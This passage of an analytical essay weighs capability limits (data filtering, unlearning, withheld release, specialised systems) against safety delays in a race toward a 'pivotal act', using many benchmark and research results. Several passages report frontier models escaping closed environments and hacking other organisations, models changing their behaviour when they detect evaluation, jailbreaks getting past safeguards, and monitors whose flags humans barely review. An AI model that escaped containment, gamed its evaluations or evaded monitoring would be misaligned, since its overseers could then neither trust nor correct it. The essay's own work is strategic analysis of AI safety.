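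Unlearning left the model knowing the least about medicine, but a small amount of medical text was enough to undo it. Suppression during training did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology and took about 14 times as much medical text to undo. That was still only two million tokens, or about 0.01% of the training data for a model of this size. Anyone with a copy of the model and a supply of medical articles could bring its predictions of medical text back to normal, although it still did worse on medical questions. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted far more retraining, but their team measured answers to questions about biological threats, so the two results are not directly comparable.

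Filtering also depends on recognising the dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of documents on hazardous biology, but fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer therefore has to lose useful material or let some dangerous material through. Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid this by steering what the model learned about biology into a reserved part of the network, then deleting that part after training. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this handled wrongly labelled text better than filtering did, but slowed the learning of everything else by 6%.

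For a careful project, the bigger problem is that its AI may be able to use the filtered-out information without having been trained on it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage about as well as an unfiltered one. An AI with internet access could look up the missing subject, so its developer would also have to restrict what it can read after training.

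Some of the most worrying abilities are not bodies of facts, which makes them harder to filter out of training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws a similar contrast between scientific knowledge, which a model may robustly lack, and tendencies such as toxicity. A developer can identify and remove virology textbooks, but there is no comparable set of texts to remove if it wants an AI that cannot manipulate people, because people's motives appear in nearly everything they write.

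The act may rule out some filters. An AI that has to design molecular machines needs chemistry and much of biology, so the developer can't make it safe by removing those subjects. Filtering suits acts that need little knowledge related to the dangerous subjects. For example, a model can repair software without knowing any virology.

### Withholding abilities at release

Some developers leave the knowledge in the model and control who can use it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026 but lets only a small group of testers use its full hacking abilities. Anthropic also withheld some abilities when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. A company can train a model to refuse certain requests, use other AI systems to block dangerous questions and answers, or give trusted customers a less restricted version.

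Limiting only what the public can use puts the developer at little disadvantage in the race. The developer loses some sales and has to maintain the controls, but it has already trained the full model and can keep using it internally. If the planned action requires hacking skill, for instance to find and repair vulnerable software, the developer can still use the full model for it.

The controls limit a system less reliably than a lack of knowledge does. Rathi and Radford point out that people keep finding easy jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They conclude that removing a capability from a base model is extremely hard once the model has it. A rival that steals the model can also retrain it and run it without the surrounding filters.

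Restricting release also does nothing about danger inside the company. Frontier models under test have already escaped their closed environments and hacked into other organisations, according to Be Giant. Rules about what customers may do don't protect against such accidents. In the plan MIRI described, the developer's own AI is the thing most likely to kill everyone, so restricting release limits the wrong system. It can still help protect a lead by slowing the spread of dangerous abilities to others.

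O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two methods. A company could filter a sensitive subject out of its model and keep the material in a separate database that only trusted users may connect to the model. The model would then do most of its work without the knowledge and have it only when a trusted user needs it.

### Domain products on a general base

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, announced a programme in November 2025 that sounds like a plan for specialised systems. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes very advanced AI that works on particular human problems, tends to stay within one domain and has limited autonomy. Suleyman expects a series of such systems to be easier to control than one unlimited superintelligence, and hopes they will provide almost all the benefits.

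His best example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. Although its task is narrow, MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs other AI models through a diagnosis, and those models can be general. If Microsoft builds its medical AI on a frontier model, somebody still has to train that model and take the risks that involves.

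Suleyman also wants to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and cope with daily life, a role that spans more than one domain. His limits apply more clearly to the products' purpose and autonomy than to the knowledge built into the underlying models.

Microsoft's AI chief takes two positions on competition that are hard to reconcile. He rejects "narratives about a race to AGI", but also wants his team to be the best place in the world to build AI. He concedes that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together. This concession is significant because Microsoft has far more money and computing power than LawZero, yet he does not claim that the safer approach would win against unrestricted rivals by itself.

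### What each choice does to the timing

The test from the start allows a rough comparison of these choices. Suppose again that the rival needs 36 months to reach dangerous capability. A developer that filters a general model trains almost as much as its rival does, so f is close to 1. If the 6% slowdown that Shilov and colleagues measured applied to the whole project, it would add about two months. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues used would add at most eleven days.

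Both are small compared with the 18 months that safety work would add at Yudkowsky's figure of 50%. Filtering helps in the race if it removes more safety work than it adds, for example by making one kind of disaster so unlikely that the team can spend less time guarding against it. Filtering cannot remove most of the safety work, because the filtered model is still a general one that has learned to plan, write software and understand people.

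| Choice | Share of the rival's path, f | Main cost in time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain | Possibly well below 1, if the domain covers the act | Retraining for every further task | The system cannot perform the whole act |
| Scientist AI | Near 1, if it must match the frontier's intelligence | Developing and scaling an untested method | Misuse, honest errors, unsafe agents built around it |
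| Filtering or unlearning | Near 1 | A few per cent of training, plus almost all other safety work | Every danger outside the removed subject |
| Withheld release | Near 1 | Maintaining controls, plus all other safety work | Accidents inside the company, jailbreaks, theft |
| Domain products on a general base | Near 1, counting the base model | Building the product after the base model | Every danger of the base model |

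If LawZero's strongest claim is correct, its method needs no extra time for safety. Then f is 1 and τ is 0, and the project needs a head start only as long as the act takes. LawZero does not have that head start because it began years after the leading companies. A frontier company that adopted the method early might have one, but it would have to trust an unproven design enough to risk its position on it.

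A frontier developer could combine several of these limits, such as filtering out virology, restricting hacking tools and giving each product a narrow job, and fall at most a few months behind where it would otherwise have been. Its systems would be somewhat safer, particularly against misuse by customers, but it would still need to do nearly all of the alignment work that limiting capabilities was meant to reduce.

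Of the five methods, only training for one domain could make f much smaller. A developer might then perform the act long before anyone has a dangerous general model, if a system without general knowledge can do the work well enough.

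## Checking whether specialised systems keep up with general ones

Training for one domain helps the careful project only if the specialised system masters its task well before general systems become dangerous. The best-known argument against expecting this comes from an essay that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. Sutton's claim was about how people build AI, whatever its purpose, though the essay is easily misread as a prediction that broad systems will beat narrow ones.

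### What the bitter lesson claims

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power have been the most effective, by a large margin. He attributed this to the exponential fall in the price of computation. A research team with a fixed budget can improve its program quickly by building in expert knowledge of the problem. But in slightly more time than one project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use all of it overtakes the team's program.

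In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The methods that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton writes that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Each example comes from a single domain, however. The program that beat Kasparov could only play chess, although its method was general because search works on many kinds of problem.

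AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, illustrates the difference between having a narrow purpose and relying on human knowledge. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. DeepMind used the same learning algorithm for all three but trained a separate network for each game. Each network had a very narrow purpose, but none contained any human strategy. This matches Sutton's recommendation that designers build in methods for discovering structure and leave out their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry.

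A developer of specialised systems can also follow the bitter lesson. To build a chemistry system, it would collect as much chemical data as possible, choose a simple design that improves with more computing power, and let training find the rules instead of writing them into the program by hand.

### What would turn it into an objection

The bitter lesson counts against a narrow-first strategy only if breadth also gives general systems an advantage. Skills might transfer between domains, so that a model trained on everything becomes better at chemistry than a model trained on chemistry alone. Or broad products might earn so much more than narrow ones that developers of general systems can buy far more computing power. Without transfer, a model that divided its training equally among 100 subjects would need 100 times a specialist's computing power to train as much on each subject.

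Factual knowledge seems to transfer poorly, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned very little medicine from the rest of their training data. Those models were small, however, and skills such as planning and checking work may transfer better than facts.

Transfer is easier to find between related problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes GPhyT, a model trained on 1.8 terabytes of physics simulations. GPhyT performed up to 29 times better than specialised models and could handle physical problems unlike those in its training data. But it only simulates physics, so it is still a specialised system, with a broad specialty. A careful developer could choose an equally broad specialty and still leave out software, persuasion and politics.

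The claim about money is plausible, but I know of no good measurement of it.

 

Stanford HAI found that most AI models for science come from universities and government institutions, whereas companies dominate general-purpose AI. This fits the idea that broad products attract more investment, but it does not show that specialised projects fail for lack of money. More chips are of little use to a team that has learned what it can from the available measurements and must wait for a laboratory to produce new ones. A specialised project can also have a rich sponsor, as AlphaFold did in Google.

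Neither claim is true or false for every domain, so the narrow-first strategy depends on how specialised systems have actually done.

### Programming and mathematics contests

OpenAI has compared a system that its engineers specialised by hand with a later general model on the same problems. The problems came from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students with a maximum score of 600. OpenAI (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, explains that its entry, o1-ioi, began as the company's general reasoning model o1. Engineers gave the model further training on difficult programming problems and then designed a contest strategy around it:

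1. The engineers split each problem into its separately scored parts, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each part.
2. The model also wrote test inputs. The system ran the programs on them and grouped those that gave identical outputs.
3. The system ranked the groups, using a learned score and penalties for failed tests, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

During the contest o1-ioi scored 213 points, close to the middle of the human field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general model with more reinforcement learning. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. These scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI's engineers had not designed a contest strategy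 for o3, but during training it had learned to write a slow, simple solution and check its faster program against that.

This is an example of the bitter lesson, since more training beat a strategy that people had designed by hand. It is weaker evidence about how systems built for narrow purposes compare with those built for broad ones, because o1-ioi was a tuned general model and o3 had much more computing power behind it than o1. The tuning kept o1-ioi ahead of OpenAI's general models for five months at most, since the contest took place in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's score in February 2025.

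General models also caught up in olympiad mathematics. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof had learned by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the system took up to three days on some of them.

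A year later, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. The comparison with AlphaProof is loose, because the problems were different and Google had prepared its model with extra mathematical material. One advantage of AlphaProof for a cautious developer is that a computer can confirm its proofs, while human graders had to read the general models' answers. However, general models can also learn to write proofs in Lean, which a computer could then check in the same way.

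*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) reports the most impressive recent result for specialisation. A team at NVIDIA prepared the company's general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, for IOI 2026 by training it on contest solutions written by another general model, GLM-5.2. During the contest, their system wrote hundreds of programs for each problem, submitted ten, and used the scores to write better ones, repeating this for five rounds. It scored 535.4 points, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, but the team kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The system used up to 760 GPUs at once.

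Specialised training accounts for only part of that score. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, Nemotron-3-Ultra earned 45.5% of the points before its contest training and 59.4% afterwards, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. The team then compressed the model, which lowered its score to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. The team judged that many attempts by a weaker model would do better than fewer attempts by a stronger one. With the same feedback and hardware, GLM-5.2 might have scored at least as well in the contest.

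Ficek and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time, compared with Ultra's 55 billion. Intensive contest training made up for this difference in size, raising Nano's score on the 2025 problems from 21.7% to 48.5%, slightly above Ultra's score without such training. But Ultra reached 50.7% after a single pass through fewer than half as many examples from the same source.

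### Language models for science and teaching

Developers have also adapted language models to whole fields of knowledge, and these models have done worse against general ones. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory evidence such as spectra, microscope images and photographs of gels. The 24 general models answered 37.3% correctly on average, and the four science-specialised models answered 25.0%. The best general model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached 54.9%, and the best specialised one reached 29.0%.

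Han and colleagues caution that their comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training and settings. All four specialised models also belong to one family, Intern. The questions test more than scientific knowledge, since the most common kind of error was typically failing to read an image precisely.

The gap is smaller in education. In *ELBench*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared seven general models with two versions of InnoSpark, a model its developers adapted for teaching. On practical tasks, such as explaining a concept or guiding a student through a problem, the InnoSpark models scored 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100. The general models averaged 89.1, and two of them scored below InnoSpark. This part of the test had only 45 tasks, so the difference means little. The InnoSpark models came last at judging what would best support a student's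 development, scoring 65.9 and 65.2 against an average of 72.8.

According to Jiang and colleagues, InnoSpark was among the strongest education models available, yet general models matched or overtook it through ordinary updates within months of its release. A careful developer whose project took several years would face the same problem, because the general models it had to beat at the end would be much better than those it had measured at the start.

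An astronomy test helps to separate the effect of specialisation from those of a model's age and size. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) tested models on 204 written questions from the US astronomy olympiad. Another AI marked each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). AstroSage 70B, which is specialised in astronomy, averaged 0.33, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older general model of the same size, averaged 0.26. The much newer general model GPT-5.5 averaged 0.71.

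Specialised models did not always beat even general models of similar size. A smaller version of AstroSage scored 0.08 above its general counterpart, but another astronomy model, AstroLLaMA, scored 0.04 below its general counterpart. Lama and colleagues stress that their test included none of the strongest current models adapted to astronomy, so the result does not show that adapting one would be useless.

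The table compares the astronomy result with two programming results. The first row uses ratings from simulated contests on the website CodeForces, where a higher rating is better.

| Test | General model of similar size or origin | Specialised model | Best general model compared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeForces contests | o1: 1673 | o1-ioi: 2214 | o3: 2724 | OpenAI |
| IOI 2025, single attempts | Nemotron-3-Ultra: 45.5% | Contest version of Ultra: 59.4% | GLM-5.2: 66.0% | Ficek and colleagues |
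| Astronomy olympiad | Llama 3.1 70B: 0.26 | AstroSage 70B: 0.33 | GPT-5.5: 0.71 | Lama and colleagues |

In all three rows, the specialised model did better than a comparable general model, but a stronger general model did better still. Tuning therefore helps, but a developer with the best general model can tune it too. A developer with a weaker model may not catch up by tuning.

Such an advantage could shorten the head start the careful project needs by some months. Suppose that tuning brings forward the capability needed for the act by five months, the longest that o1-ioi's advantage can have lasted, and that a rival needs 36 months to reach dangerous capability. If the act would otherwise need the full dangerous level, f falls from 1 to 31/36, or about 0.86. With Yudkowsky's 50% for τ, the required head start drops from 18 months to 10.5, plus the time the act takes. This estimate is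 generous to the careful project, because the rival can also tune its models and reach dangerous capability sooner.

### Systems built for one scientific task

Specialised systems have a much better record when they work directly with scientific data. In 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins with nearly the accuracy of laboratory experiments. No general model of the time could do anything comparable. If a pivotal act had needed only protein structures, a careful developer could have performed it years before anyone had a dangerous general system.

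AlphaFold's later development also shows how a specialised system can follow the bitter lesson. AlphaFold 2 had a good deal of built-in knowledge about protein geometry. In AlphaFold 3 (2024), DeepMind removed much of that knowledge and used diffusion, a technique familiar from image generators, to place the atoms. The new system could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but it remained a tool for biochemistry.

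Small models have done well in molecular biology. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, with 111 million parameters, outperformed the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a test of how well models predict the effects of mutations. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model with 40 billion. The larger model was probably Evo 2, which was also trained on DNA, so this result would show one specialised system beating another.

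Both small models receive alignments, which line up related sequences from different species to show which parts are shared and which have changed. The input therefore already contains biologists' knowledge of where to find evidence of evolution. This is close to the kind of help that Sutton expects more computing power to make unnecessary, and larger models may yet overtake these two. But an advantage that lasts a few years could be enough for a project with a deadline.

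Weather forecasting is another success. FourCastNet 3 produces a 60-day global forecast in less than four minutes, according to Stanford HAI, and runs 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. Forecasters have decades of measurements to train on and can soon check their predictions against the actual weather.

Specialised systems rarely compete with general models directly, because a general model can use one as a tool. For example, a rival with access to AlphaFold can use it alongside its own general model. The specialised developer would keep its advantage only by keeping its system secret. That fits MIRI's plan, but academic scientists usually share their work.

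### The case for specialisation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argue more broadly for building specialised systems. They first argue that human intelligence is not general. People are good at the tasks that mattered for their survival, they say, and don't notice how much else they cannot do. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, plays badly compared with a computer.

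They argue that an AI system that divides its limited capacity among many tasks has less for each, and that learning one task can make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning algorithm works best on every possible problem. They point to large models that send each query to specialised groups of parameters as evidence that developers already accept this. They expect a system that has to predict protein structures and also fold laundry to be worse at the protein task than a specialist, unless it develops specialised parts of its own.

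The theorem supports specialisation less than it seems to, because it covers all conceivable problems, and most of those have no pattern that any system could learn. Real problems in science and engineering share much of their structure, so a single method can do well on many of them. The argument from limited resources assumes that both developers have similar resources, but a general developer with a far larger budget might spend more on proteins alone than the specialist can. And if large models already contain specialised parts, a general developer can have many specialised systems within one model.

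Goldfeder and colleagues accept the bitter lesson. They expect that, as computing power grows, designers will need less knowledge of proteins to build a system that predicts protein structures, but that the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. AlphaFold 3 fits this description well.

They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure its progress by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system would not be limited in the sense that the careful project needs, because it might specialise in one task today and learn to hack next week. Its safety would depend on the operators' control over what it learned next, so the proposal supports specialisation as a way to improve performance but gives little support to it as a safety measure.

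Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already objected in December 2025 to the claim about human intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, his objection was that LeCun's side confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that a human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

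Both sides could be right about brains without settling which project can act first. Hassabis's company built AlphaFold, a specialised system, and Gemini, a general one, and each was the right choice for its purpose. Whether a specialised system would let the careful project act sooner depends on what work the act requires.

### When specialisation wins

Specialised systems have done best where developers had dense data, an accurate simulator, or answers that a computer could check. AlphaFold had about 170,000 known protein structures, and AlphaZero could play as many games as DeepMind's computing budget allowed. Stanford HAI finds that the clearest breakthroughs in AI for science are concentrated in fields with strong existing data infrastructure. Jiang and colleagues argue that the benefits of specialisation last longest where correctness is easy to check, as in competition mathematics,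 code and clinical diagnosis. No such check exists for good teaching, which may be why extra training in education achieved so little.

Checkable answers do not seem to be enough to keep a specialised system ahead. Programs and formal proofs are among the easiest things to check, yet general models overtook the specialised ones in both fields. Developers of general models can train with the same checks, and their models already learn from text full of textbooks, code and solutions. Proteins, genomes and weather are different because the crucial information is in measurements that rarely appear in ordinary text. A specialised system probably keeps its lead longest when it learns from such data.

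For a specialised system to keep up, the task must also stay inside its domain. In Han and colleagues' tests, the 28 models averaged 38.6% on questions within one scientific discipline and 32.0% on questions that crossed disciplines. The cross-disciplinary questions may have been harder for other reasons, but a pivotal act would almost certainly involve more than three sciences.

A developer could respond by having people, or a modest general model, coordinate several specialists. Stanford HAI describes ChemAgents, a robotic chemistry laboratory controlled by Llama 3.1 70B, the general model that did poorly in the astronomy test. The laboratory synthesised chemicals and improved its procedures autonomously. If the specialists handle the difficult parts of the task, the coordinator may not need to be near the frontier, and f could stay low. This approach works only for an act that people know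 how to divide in advance.

### Whether the candidate acts qualify

Designing molecular machines that could destroy GPUs is the task most similar to AlphaFold's, but it only partly meets the conditions. Protein structures are plentiful, but there is no comparable collection of working self-replicating machines to learn from, and a simulation would have to predict how such machines behave for long periods in uncontrolled surroundings. Stanford HAI notes a persistent gap between what AI can propose and what scientists can afford to test. A specialist system might therefore design useful components early, but the developer would still need years of experiments, so a lower f would come with a larger d. The developer would also have to direct the machines and survive the reaction of governments, and a system cannot learn how to do either from protein data.

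A computer can check some results in safety research, such as whether a proof is valid or how often a monitor catches faults that researchers have planted. It cannot as easily check whether a test for honesty would still work on a more capable AI, because nobody has a collection of such systems with correct labels. This part of the work resembles educational judgement more than protein prediction, so specialised training may add little to a good general model.

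A developer that wants to give governments evidence could demonstrate automated hacking with a specialised system, because anyone can see whether it broke into a test computer. But governments would want to know what the rivals' general models can do. A developer can hardly show that with a system designed to lack their breadth, so it may have to test general models instead.

Repairing software is the best candidate. Code is abundant, developers can build realistic test networks, and a computer can test a repair by running the attack again. These features also make software easy for general models to learn. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on AI systems that test computer security by attacking it, and found that specialised designs improved efficiency, but mostly within narrow classes of task. The careful project would probably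 get the best results by tuning a strong general model, which saves it some months but leaves f close to 1. A purpose-built system could lower f much further only if the project found a part of computer security that depends on data general models do not have, such as private records of faults in chips and industrial equipment.

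## Estimating how much time safety and limits add

A careful developer that tunes a strong general model still has to cover almost all of its rival's path, so f is close to 1 and the race depends mainly on τ, the fraction of extra time that safety work and limits add. If the rival needs 36 months, every ten percentage points of τ add 3.6 months to the required head start.

### Yudkowsky's 50% or two years

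Yudkowsky proposed in 2017 that a responsible project with a better than 25% chance of success will ordinarily need at least 50% more serial time than a corner-cutting project with equal ideas and computing power, or two years more, whichever is less. The two figures are equal when the corner-cutting project takes four years. In a shorter race the 50% applies, so the minimum delay is 18 months if the rival needs 36 months, and six months if it needs 12. In a longer race the minimum stays at 24 months, so τ, the delay as a fraction of the rival's time, has a lower minimum. If the rival needs six years, τ is at least a third.

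Yudkowsky's wording leaves unclear whether his 50% already includes any time that the responsible project saves by aiming lower. That project builds "an aligned advanced AI", which he discusses as an AGI restricted to particular tasks, while the careless project builds an unlimited superintelligence. If the saving is included, he was estimating the product (1+τ)f, and a developer can't subtract a further saving for its lower target. Taking 0.5 as the value of τ alone is more favorable to the plan.

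He also listed what he expected to take up the time. The responsible team has to build parts that its rival skips, such as monitoring tools and a separate AI, trained on different data, that inspects the main one. When somebody proposes a new technique, colleagues have to examine and often rework it. The AI has to wait for a person's approval before taking major actions. Before it does anything important, programmers question it at length about what it expects to happen, while others study its internal workings. When the system does something strange, the team stops to find out why, whereas a rival would try patches until the system seemed to work again.

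The responsible team also gives up most self-improvement. Yudkowsky would let the AI optimise only those parts of itself that are small, fairly safe and not vital for the programmers to understand. The programmers must then make by hand the other improvements that a reckless project's AI would make to itself.

### Rockets, secure software and neural networks

Yudkowsky supported the 50% figure with comparisons from other fields. Engineers check a space probe with extra care because they can't correct it after launch. OpenBSD's developers, who were building an operating system designed for security, had to approve every piece of code, which he guessed added far more than 50% to the time each feature took. Surgeons would work faster if they operated on large plants instead of people and were allowed to kill a tenth of the plants.

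Some of these comparisons measure money instead of time. Yudkowsky says NASA wrote almost faultless software for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. But several reviewers can read the same code at once, so we can infer little about the delay from the cost.

The comparison with secure software only partly fits modern AI. The OpenBSD team can approve each piece of code because a person wrote it. Training sets the billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody approves them one by one, so a larger model doesn't take proportionally longer to review. But the developer loses the assurance that such a review gave. Yudkowsky wanted to keep large, opaque networks out of the most trusted parts of the system. A team that followed this rule strictly could hardly use a language model as its main system and would have to invent a different kind of AI, which could add much more than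 50% to the development time. In practice, companies put monitors and ordinary code around a network they don't fully understand.

The rocket comparison holds up better, because AI developers also struggle to test their product under the conditions that matter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes models that increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. It also reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A developer might therefore test for months longer and learn little. This difficulty also makes Yudkowsky's condition hard to apply, since no developer can tell how much safety work would bring its chance of success above 25%.

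Human approval is already scarce. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and that people read about 50 of them. Reading every flagged record would take about 2,000 times as much reviewing. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, but an AI that needs permission would still have to wait for each answer.

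Yudkowsky also argued more generally that people underestimate how long projects take, especially in AI, so anyone who expects safety to add only 10% is probably ignoring difficulties that always turn up. This is sound advice for planning, but it is less useful for predicting a race, because the project that cuts corners will also run late. Only the unexpected difficulties that come from safety work raise τ, and Yudkowsky had no data that separated these from the rest.

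### Lost performance, money and delay

The term "alignment tax" covers different costs, which affect a race very differently. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher Tan (2026) uses it for the delay that safety testing causes a developer. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, distinguished between the costs around the end of 2022 in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

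A performance tax is ability that a model loses through alignment. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra computing a developer needs to recover that ability when the model is used. If the aligned model must try every task twice to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%. If a share q of tasks needs k attempts and the rest need one, the tax is q(k − 1), so needing four attempts on 10% of tasks gives a tax of 30%. Leike wrote 40%, but *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* (2023) pointed out that he had forgotten to subtract the attempt the model would have made anyway. A loss can also occur during training. Shilov and colleagues measured 6% slower learning when they isolated biology in a small model.

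A development tax is the staff, data and computing needed to align a model. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, cost OpenAI 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He thought aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort, so the percentage should fall as models become more expensive.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a trained model to one that is sufficiently aligned. The steps happen in sequence and include collecting examples of good answers, training on them, collecting people's comparisons of answers, training again and evaluating the result. This took about nine months for GPT-3. About two years later, OpenAI could do it within three months because it reused much of its data and code. Leike warned that this improvement would not last, because developers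 would need new methods once models did work that people struggle to judge, and the old data and code would not help much.

Delay is the only one of these three taxes that counts directly in the test. A project that wants to perform a pivotal act can accept poor performance if it has enough computers to make up for it. Leike made the same argument about AI that does safety research. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of what the next model costs to develop, a performance tax of 1,000% would raise the bill to 11%, which a developer could afford. But he thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch and the company needs their money to develop its next model.

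The total delay depends on how the developer organises the work. Suppose a developer trains a new generation of models every six months for three years, and each generation needs three months of safety work. If it starts training each generation while still doing safety work on the previous one, only the safety work on the last generation adds delay, and τ is about 8%. If it finishes the safety work on each generation before starting the next, it loses three months six times, or 18 months in total, which matches Yudkowsky's 50%.

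The second developer is much closer to the one Yudkowsky had in mind. It needs to wait if it uses each model to help build the next, because a fault in one model could carry over into its successors. So τ could be large even if measurements of a single model, like Leike's, look reassuring.

### When safety work pays for itself

Some alignment work makes a model better. Evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. The original model only continued text, and people had trouble getting it to help them. Leike called this a negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) likewise disputes the assumption that a tax of zero is the best developers can hope for.

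These gains are real, but they don't make τ negative. Leike compared an aligned model with a raw one, while τ compares the careful project with a rival that wants to win. The rival will also train its model to follow instructions, because customers pay for it and because an AI that ignores its users is little help in research. Both projects will do the safety work that helps them compete, so that work doesn't affect τ. The difference comes from work that a careless company would skip, such as waiting for test results or investigating a fault that customers never notice. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 image generator may be an example. It launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and Leike noted that both competitors were more widely used, although they also differed from it in other ways.

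A developer could still gain an advantage by finding a useful safety method first and keeping it secret. Publishing the method would make rivals safer but give up the advantage.

According to the *Alignment Tax* entry, Christiano distinguishes paying the tax from reducing it. Developers can reduce it by making existing methods easier to align or by advancing methods that are already easier to align. This research takes years, but it adds no serial time to the last stage of the race if the project finishes it before then.

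### How much AI speeds up AI research

The self-improvement that Yudkowsky's responsible project gives up was hypothetical in 2017, but companies now use their own models to build the next ones. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026. Between February and August, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. "Leads" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result.

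These figures measure how much work the AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives. Thomas Kwa of the evaluation group METR started a discussion of what Anthropic's code output implies, and one commenter there described a limit on how much faster coding can help. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work, then even instant coding can at most double their output.

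Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

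That review was part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. For the assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

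A rival's advantage depends mainly on how much of this comes from AI. METR guessed perhaps 80%, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The twofold figure is uncertain. It fell to as low as 1.1 under some choices of analysis, and to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, part of the measured acceleration comes from starting scores that were too low.

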